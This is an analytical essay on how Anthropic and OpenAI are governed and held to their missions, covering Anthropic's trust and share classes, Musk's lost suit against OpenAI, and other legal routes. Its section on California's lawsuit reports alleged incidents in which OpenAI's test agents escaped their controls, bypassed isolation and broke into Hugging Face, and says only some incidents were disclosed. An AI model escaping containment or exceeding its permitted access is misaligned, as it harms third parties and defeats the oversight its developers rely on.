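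In October 2026, the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

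The trust has been slow to use its main power, which is to choose a majority of the board. According to Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site, the phase-in of that power ended in November 2024. But the directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority until it appointed Narasimhan on 14 April 2026, about 17 months later. In May one of those directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, probably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. Between the end of the phase-in and that date, the trust's directors were a majority for less than seven weeks.

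It makes sense to take time choosing a director, because many qualified technology executives run companies that buy from Anthropic or compete with it, and a poor choice could do more harm than a short vacancy. However, loops points out that under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke tied votes unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's delay therefore left Dario Amodei with the deciding vote if the board split evenly.

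### Five classes of stock

Anthropic calls its capital and governance structure "novel" on the cover of its prospectus. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of common stock in detail. The general vote covers most matters put to stockholders, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose.

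| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the co-founders in their own names | One vote a share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
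| F | Founder LLC, owned by the co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can cast the whole 50.1%, as Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

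Class F ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, which slows anyone trying to take over the company by replacing directors. Class T has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that.

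The listing also gave the founders control of another board seat. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors and preferred investors elected one. The general vote, which the founders control, now decides all three seats.

### The trust against the founders

As Anthropic began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who would get to say no if the mission and commercial interests conflicted. For example, a new model might have worrying test results, and the trust's directors might want three more months of testing while the founders' directors want to release it now.

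| Situation | For more testing | For release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled, both sides united | 4 | 3 | More testing |
| One trust seat empty | 3 | 3 | A tie, which the chief executive would break under the October 2026 rules |
| All seats filled, one trust director favours release | 3 | 4 | Release |

The trust can't tell the directors it chooses how to vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, so it has to influence decisions through its advice and its choice of directors. Some press accounts give it far more power. For example, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop the company's decisions. Unlike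 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's trust can't halt a release.

If one of the trust's directors sides with the founders, the trust can remove that director and elect another. This is a serious threat over several years but little help in a dispute over one release. The trust left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months, while the model in the example could reach customers within a week.

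According to Zinner, filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority. If it can't get approval for a candidate, the fourth seat may stay empty and the vote may be tied at three to three.

With all four seats filled, the trust's directors could delay a model and also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive by four votes to three, since boards normally have that power. The founders could keep him on the board, and staff might leave with him. Anthropic's board would then have the same problem as OpenAI's did in November 2023, except that Amodei and his allies would still hold a majority of the general vote.

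### The founders against public investors

Public investors cannot win a general vote against united founders. Class A shares carry 49.9% of the total vote, so if holders of 90% of the Class A votes wanted Anthropic to cut its safety research and pay a dividend, they would have 44.9% of the total. The founders hold the other 50.1%, and they also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so their actual share is somewhat higher. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

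The result changes if the founders are divided. If three support the proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so 90% of them count in favour and the proposal passes with 90% of the total.

Fewer people are needed to control the vote as founders leave. Today four of the seven founders must agree, but once only three remain, two of them can cast the whole 50.1%. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away 98% of his shares without losing his say in this vote.

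Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock after the offering, have no general vote because their shares are Class N. But Anthropic's partners have power that does not depend on votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023, when it had no vote on the board but its offer to hire the staff helped bring Altman back. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Contracts with suppliers determine when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these contracts to influence a safety decision, and the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from the share sales makes such pressure easier to resist for now.

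### Changing or dissolving the trust

The trust's drafters wanted it to be hard to undo but possible to correct. In 2023, the trustees could amend it by agreement with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose over time because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience.

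The rules have since changed. According to Longterm Wiki, an earlier certificate of incorporation allowed holders of 85% of the voting power to modify the trust starting in November 2025. A commenter, loops, read the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, found no way for stockholders to override the trust, and inferred that any such provision must be in the trust agreement. After the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

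If the old 85% threshold applied to the new general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% from the Class F share and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Without the founders, investors could reach at most 49.9%. Before the listing, a few large investors might have combined to dissolve the trust, but Amazon and Google now hold shares without a general vote. The Class F share therefore protects the trust from investors while making it more dependent on the founders.

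Employees take part in this through Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that these shares would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The founders can't remove the trust alone because they need the employees' support. This could be a valuable check if the founders lost interest in safety and the staff did not. It would be much weaker if the founders and staff both wanted to release a model and only the trust objected. At OpenAI, nearly all the staff sided with Altman against the board, and Anthropic's employees also gain when the company's value rises.

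On 7 October, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that the trust appeared to have signed was public, so outsiders had little chance to check the details. The voting agreement could matter a great deal because it might restrict which directors the trust can elect. loops argued that a company with a public benefit purpose should publish both agreements.

### Too much power or too little

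Critics disagree about what is wrong with the trust. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, objects that "mission" directors at OpenAI and Anthropic control huge companies without answering to investors, and that it isn't clear they will help humanity either. The only precedent he finds is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its founders sold it to Unilever in 2000 under a deal that gave independent directors, who appointed their own successors, the power to protect its social mission. Fried calls the result a spectacular failure.

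The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is useful but imperfect. Its independent directors oversaw a subsidiary of Unilever, which sold the brand's Israeli operations against their wishes in 2022. Anthropic has no parent company, so the trust's directors have a stronger position than those at Ben & Jerry's had. Fried's point about accountability is harder to answer. Trustees who choose their own colleagues could become complacent or adopt an eccentric view of the public good, and the public cannot vote them out.

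Other critics think the trust will do very little. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute does not expect it to be a key mechanism after the listing, since it has no authority over daily decisions. A former Anthropic employee doubted that it has any meaningful power. The trust was designed not to have daily authority. Shareholders of ordinary companies don't make daily decisions either, but their power to replace the board still matters. The trust's slowness in filling its seats is better evidence that it will do little.

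The case that the trust is strong rests mostly on what it can prevent. If a buyer offered a very high price for Anthropic, a merger would normally need the board's approval, and four directors chosen by people with no shares to sell could refuse it. The board would normally also have to approve a proposal to drop Anthropic's public benefit status before shareholders voted on it, and under Delaware's default rule the founders' 50.1% would be enough to win that vote. The trust's directors are therefore an important protection against major changes that the founders might want. That protection depends on all four seats being filled, because with one empty the founders' side could win a tied vote if the old tie-break still applied.

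The trust is less suited to stopping a dangerous release, which requires quick judgement, technical knowledge and information from inside the company. It could improve without a change in the law by filling its seats promptly, adding a trustee who can assess dangerous capabilities, and electing a director who can do the same.

### Why the founders keep control

Anthropic justifies giving the co-founders a majority by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites people familiar with the plan who say it was also meant to insulate the co-founders from shareholder pressure. KSL adds that Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into authoritarian or otherwise dangerous hands, which is a reason to make a hostile takeover difficult.

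Special voting shares are common at technology companies whose founders claim no such mission. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders want protection from investors whether they have a mission or simply like being in charge, so the Class F share is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

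The structure prevents an activist investor from buying shares, electing three directors who oppose expensive safety work and pressing the rest of the board to cut it. But the founders, unlike the trustees, have a large financial stake in the company. At the offering price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, and even a founder who keeps a pledge to give away 80% will have about $4 billion left. The structure protects the mission from people who care mainly about money, but this protection depends on the seven founders not becoming such people themselves.

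Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discussed the structure with Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies unequal voting rights and companies that serve more than their stockholders. They asked, among other things, what would make a commitment to safety precautions last even when it conflicts sharply with profit. The Class F share can make the founders' control durable, but it doesn't oblige them to keep any particular precaution. The trust is meant to outlast the founders, but its purpose includes balancing safety against profit, and the founders and employees can overrule it. Anthropic's structure therefore determines who will make the hard decisions much more firmly than it constrains those decisions.

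Tangermann quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, who took a similar view. She said the trust and the founders have the power, so people either trust them to balance society's interests properly or they don't.

### What the prospectus tells investors about profit

Anthropic warns investors on the first page of its prospectus that their financial interests are not its only concern. It also directs readers to risk factors about its governance structure, and elsewhere warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

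These warnings help the mission a little. If the board later gives up $10 billion by delaying a model, stockholders who bought shares at the listing will find it hard to argue that Anthropic misled them about its priorities. However, the warnings don't commit Anthropic to giving up any profit. They are easy to write and protect the company from lawsuits, so a company with no intention of giving up revenue would have good reason to include them too.

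Mowshowitz headed one part of his commentary "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but he thought that in the filing Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He argued that the company wanted to present a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. That isn't surprising in a document written to sell shares. He also found that Anthropic's core business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A director who believes that will find it very hard to vote for a long delay, even if the certificate allows one.

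Investors who had access to these warnings still paid $83 a share, and the price closed at $88.91 the next day. They may have agreed with Anthropic that safety is good for business, or they may have expected the mission to give way when it conflicted with business, but we can't tell which from the share price.

### The public benefit fund

On 18 October 2026, eight days before the filing, Anthropic announced a fund that would hold part of its stock for public purposes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) set the initial commitment at 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The fund's 846.8 million Class N shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Anthropic suggested it might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, for example if AI puts many people out of work. It ruled out using the stock for lobbying or political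 giving.

The board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. If each step is half of the baseline, a tripling in value would allow four additions, or 8%. If each step is a 50% rise on the one before, a tripling would allow only two, or 4%, because the third requires about 3.4 times the baseline.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, which is sensible if nobody yet knows what help people will need. But unlike shares given to an independent charity, shares put into the fund stay under Anthropic's control. The public can count the money as given only once the fund pays someone outside the company.

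The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a separate charity, and the law requires it to use its larger stake for its charitable purpose. Anthropic could give outsiders more reason to rely on its fund by publishing a schedule for grants and letting people without a stake in the company, such as the trustees, choose the recipients.

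## Who can take a company to court for breaking its mission

Almost nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can sue either company for abandoning its mission. State attorneys general can sue to protect OpenAI's charity, while directors, some donors and large stockholders have narrower rights. Elon Musk got further than any other private plaintiff when he took OpenAI to trial in 2026. He lost because he had sued too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The main government actions under way in late 2026 rest on consumer protection and public safety laws instead.

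### Why users and the public have no claim

OpenAI's charter says its primary duty is to humanity, but this doesn't by itself give everyone the right to sue if the company breaks it. American courts hear a claim only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it, which usually requires having been harmed individually. A ChatGPT user who thinks OpenAI has put profit first has lost nothing that everyone else hasn't also lost. Her contract with OpenAI covers the service, not the mission, and the law on public benefit corporations gives her no claim either.

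If anyone could enforce a mission to benefit humanity, one person could sue OpenAI for releasing a medical model too early and another for releasing it too late, and both might be sincere. Competitors could sue just to slow it down. The law therefore leaves the public's claim to the attorney general, and other people can only ask that official to act. Public Citizen did so in 2024, when it asked California's attorney general to review OpenAI's nonprofit status. After Musk first sued, Public Citizen wrote again to point out his allegations, as its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* explains.

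### Attorneys general, directors and donors

An attorney general can let a private person, called a relator, sue in the state's name. California refused this status to Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The attorney general's office said that Musk appeared to want the charity's assets "for his own use", whereas a relator generally has no personal stake, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). The objection was fair, because Musk was a competitor who had tried to buy control of the nonprofit two months earlier. When Musk's side asked again, the office said it had "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and was replying only as a courtesy, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

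Directors are better placed to sue, because California law generally lets a charity's directors and officers sue over a breach of its charitable trust. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the state's supreme court held that directors who lose their seats after suing can continue the case, so a board can't end a lawsuit by voting out the person who brought it. If the same rules apply to the OpenAI Foundation, the two directors who don't sit on the company's board, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, could sue even if the other nine opposed them. They would also know far more than any outsider. But suing colleagues is a drastic step, and a director who did it could expect little cooperation afterwards.

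Donors normally lose their say in how a gift is used once they have made it. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract is like a parent who can't control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. The main exception is a gift made for a specific purpose, which can create a charitable trust. The charity must then use the money for that purpose, and the donor may be able to enforce the trust. Musk's case depended on this exception.

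### Stockholders and the 2% threshold

Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to do the balancing that the law requires. Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. According to Open Casebook, ordinary Delaware corporations have no such minimum for suits on the company's behalf.

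The listing rule greatly reduces the stake an investor needs to sue a large AI company. At the offering price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $28 billion, more than any single founder's stake. Since the listing, an investor has needed only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at that price. OpenAI Group is not yet listed, so the 2% rule still applies to it, which meant about $10 billion of stock at its October 2025 valuation. The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more, but 200 employees with 0.01% each would have to sue together.

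The threshold is based on shares held, so Amazon and Google could sue Anthropic's directors even though their stock carries no general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably couldn't sue, because it has only one share, but it can replace the directors it elects without going to court.

A stockholder who meets the threshold would still struggle to win, because the law gives directors wide discretion over the balance. The most promising case would be against a board that never discussed the mission, or whose members had a personal stake in the outcome. Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf must generally have owned stock when the board made the decision, so a campaign group can't buy shares after a dangerous release and sue over it. Even if stockholders win, directors usually don't have to pay damages for failing to strike the balance, so a court order is the more useful remedy.

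Stockholders can also sue under section 367 claiming that a board has given up too much profit for the mission. Such a suit seems at least as likely as one for neglecting the mission, because the people who can afford $2 million of stock mostly bought it to make money.

### Musk v. Altman before the trial

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then dropped that case and sued in federal court in Oakland on 5 August. He said he had given OpenAI $38 million on condition that it remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken both conditions and enriched themselves. He had no written contract. Fortune (2025) reported that when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had given so much money without one, his lawyer answered that Musk and Altman's relationship at the time was "built on trust".

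In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She called the question of whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She added that if they had, the balance "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, the journalist Garrison Lovely took this to mean that she would have blocked the restructuring if Musk had clearly had standing. That reading is plausible, because his standing also depended on whether a trust existed.

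Her next ruling narrowed the case. In Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, she held that:

- Musk's emails with the other founders were not an express contract, although their conduct might have created an implied one.
- Musk and Zilis, neither of whom was still a director, could not sue on OpenAI's behalf.
- Musk could not claim that OpenAI's launch announcement had misled him, because he had helped to write it.
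- His fraud and charitable trust claims could go ahead.

The judge also rejected a brief from former OpenAI employees, saying that it contained factual assertions and didn't help with the legal questions. They probably knew the most about how OpenAI had changed, but they had no claim of their own and couldn't contribute to Musk's at that stage.

OpenAI then argued that Musk lacked standing because he had donated through an intermediary, so the donations weren't legally his. This was the first argument in its motion (OpenAI, 2025). Gonzalez Rogers rejected it in January 2026. She wrote that agreeing would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it may help other donors who give through intermediaries, as wealthy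 people often do.

### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company.

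OpenAI denied that anyone had promised Musk it would remain a nonprofit forever. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy said he had given his money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to merge it into Tesla. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor. The founders' 2017 emails support their claim that he demanded control. That hurts Musk's image as a defender of the charity, but it doesn't settle whether he had attached conditions to his earlier gifts.

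On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in under two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so his claim had to rest on harm after 5 August 2021. The cut-off dates for the other two counts were in November 2021 and August 2022, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

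The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion. She accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, as The Decoder (2026) reported. The court did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken one, or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Both sides then claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Musk said the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, not whether they had.

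The law scholars Ian Murray and Alexandra Andhov concluded that Musk's case against OpenAI shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations (Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). Time limits on lawsuits are especially a problem when a mission erodes slowly. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit was still in control and would receive all profits above the caps. By the time those answers looked weaker, OpenAI could say that the donor should have sued in 2019. Musk is not the most sympathetic example, because he had discussed a for-profit arm himself in 2017. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring this kind of claim, which suits slow erosion much better.

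Musk said he would appeal. On 26 May, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, about competition law. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be difficult because the time limit depended on a question of fact. Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. If Musk did win, there would probably be further proceedings in the lower court, so a ruling on the mission would still be a long way off.

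### Consumer and securities law

Several other laws can punish an AI company for conduct that also conflicts with its mission. The table gives the main ones in simplified form.

| Law | Who can sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, or a practice whose substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh |
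| Securities law on share offerings | Investors who bought shares sold under the prospectus | An important false or misleading statement in the offering documents, even if the company made it innocently |
| Securities fraud | Federal regulators, and investors who traded the shares | An important false statement made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show that they relied on it and lost money as a result |
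| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some other public lawyers, and people who lost money or property | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public |
| California's public nuisance law | Mainly public authorities | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the community shares |

A plaintiff can win under any of these laws without showing that the company betrayed its mission, and a company that had abandoned its mission could still win every case if it had said nothing false and caused no harm these laws cover.

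The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it to CBS News on 30 September (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). It was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. These demands are not a finding that either company broke the law.

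A promise to benefit humanity is probably too vague for the FTC to prove false. The agency would have a much better case against a specific false statement, such as a company's claim that it monitors all its tests when it has left some unmonitored. Consumer protection law therefore gives companies a reason to be accurate about their safety practices, but also a reason to keep their promises vague. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, and the act largely exempts genuine charities, so the agency can take action against OpenAI Group more easily than against the OpenAI Foundation.

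Securities law became more relevant to AI companies' missions when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Suppose a company's prospectus says it never releases a model before finishing its safety tests, and the public later learns that it had been skipping tests all along. If the shares fall by $10, someone who bought 1,000 of them in the offering may be able to claim up to $10,000. But if skipping the tests let the company beat a competitor and the shares rise, investors have lost nothing and can't claim damages, even if the model has harmed other people. So investors are least likely to sue when breaking the mission is profitable, which is when the mission most needs protection.

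Twitter's former investors won a jury verdict against Musk for trying to manipulate the share price before he bought the company, and in August 2026 he appealed an order that mostly upheld it, according to Mealey's *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026). The investors sued over money they had lost, and a verdict in this kind of lawsuit does not protect Twitter's users or public debate.

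### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

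Bonta has yet to prove any of this in court. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. It said that the July incident had not affected its customers' data, and that it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe up to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one for each of a million Californians who had seen a misleading statement, they would owe up to $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants court orders requiring it to stop the unlawful practices and remove the danger. The orders could matter more than the money, because a judge could enforce them for years.

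Although the complaint isn't based on charity law, part of it comes close to an accusation about the mission. Bonta blames the break-in on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". But to win, he needs to show deception, unfairness, illegality or a public nuisance, and he could do that even if every OpenAI director had sincerely put humanity first. A victory for California would be weak evidence of whether OpenAI had kept its mission, though it might make OpenAI's testing safer.

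Suing the Foundation puts Bonta in an odd position because his office is supposed to protect the Foundation's charitable assets, and any penalty the Foundation pays will come out of them. But leaving the Foundation out would have excused the body with the most authority to prevent another break-in.

### Relying on attorneys general

Attorneys general avoid most of the problems that defeated Musk. Their office gives them standing, they have more time to sue, and they have no competing business. They can demand documents that journalists and campaigners can't obtain. They can also act before the damage is done. Private critics could only write letters about OpenAI's 2024 plan to end nonprofit control, while the two attorneys general got OpenAI to change it.

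Getting those documents can still be difficult. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some material, since details of security failures can help attackers. But if an attorney general with subpoena power has to go to court without a full list of the incidents, an ordinary plaintiff would be very unlikely to get one before suing.

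Staffing is another weakness. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* that the state's intervention in a charity's corporate structure "does not happen often" and usually concerns hospitals. The state hired a New York law firm and an investment bank to help it negotiate with OpenAI. Hiring outside help works for a single transaction, but supervising a company that releases new models every few months takes permanent staff who understand AI.

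Both attorneys general are also elected, so one might go easy on a company that brings jobs and tax revenue to the state, or might sue it because most voters distrust AI companies. A successor may care less about the subject. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, also have a reason to want the restructuring to look successful, because they negotiated its conditions and told the public that these would protect safety. Bonta's willingness to sue OpenAI about a year later is good evidence that this hasn't silenced him, although he can sue over misleading statements without admitting that the conditions were too weak.

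The most serious drawback is that the public can't enforce the conditions the attorneys general negotiate. If OpenAI broke one of its restructuring conditions and both officials chose to do nothing, campaigners and former employees would probably have no standing to sue. In the penalty example from the first section, the chance that somebody with the right to sue would do so was 70%. For OpenAI's conditions, that chance depends almost entirely on the two officials' priorities.

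States could reduce this dependence by granting relator status more readily to people with relevant knowledge and no financial interest in the outcome. Former safety researchers who had given up their shares would be much better candidates than Musk was. The attorney general would still screen out frivolous cases and those brought by competitors, and could take over a case that turned out to be strong.

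## What leaders have done when keeping a promise was costly

Outsiders can rarely enforce a company's mission in court, so a lot depends on what its leaders do when keeping a promise is against their interests. OpenAI and Anthropic both have mixed records. OpenAI reportedly never delivered the computing power it promised to safety research, and Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause before it ever had to keep it. But Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms, knowing that a severe penalty would probably follow. That refusal is probably the best public evidence that any of these leaders will give up money for a principle.

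### Costly signals and cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or abandoning it. The theory paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the problem that people can't credibly reveal what they privately know or intend through cheap talk when others know they have a reason to lie. A costly signal is more credible because someone with other aims would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires.

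CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which distinguished four kinds of cost. The table gives simplified examples for an AI company.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Promising to stop training if safeguards aren't ready |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Building a test facility that has no other use |
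| Installment cost | Bit by bit in the future | Giving outside evaluators access year after year |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it may earn the money back | Research on understanding models that later improves its products |

Outsiders learn little about a leader's motives from any of these acts if most leaders who cared only for profit or power would have done the same. The same test applies when founders accept nonprofit status. Outsiders also learn little if the leader didn't foresee the losses when deciding.

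CSET's own example was Anthropic's first chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had a version of it before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but didn't release it to the public until March 2023. CSET treated the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid a hasty race. A less flattering explanation is that a small company with little computing power wasn't ready to serve millions of users. Still, a leader who wanted only market share would probably have released something sooner.

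### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. This promise was far more specific than the mission because it had an amount and a deadline, and OpenAI could easily have measured its progress.

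The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and excluded anything it bought later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 four years later, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the total.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never come close to receiving its share, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. The report relied on unnamed sources, but Leike, who had just resigned, had said publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left in the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

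OpenAI may have meant the promise when it made it. But demand for ChatGPT was growing very fast, chips were scarce, and managers choosing between paying customers and a four-year research programme could tell themselves that the research would catch up later. Or OpenAI may have made the promise to recruit safety researchers and reassure officials at a time when governments were first considering AI laws. Either way, it gave up a measurable promise once it became inconvenient. The company doesn't seem to have published any figures that rebut the report.

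### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he had expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal is much clearer evidence of sincerity than anything OpenAI did in the episode, because someone who cared mainly about money would have signed.

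Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. The signature shows that he approved this power, but it doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. OpenAI removed the provision and released most former employees from the ban on criticism within days of the first report.

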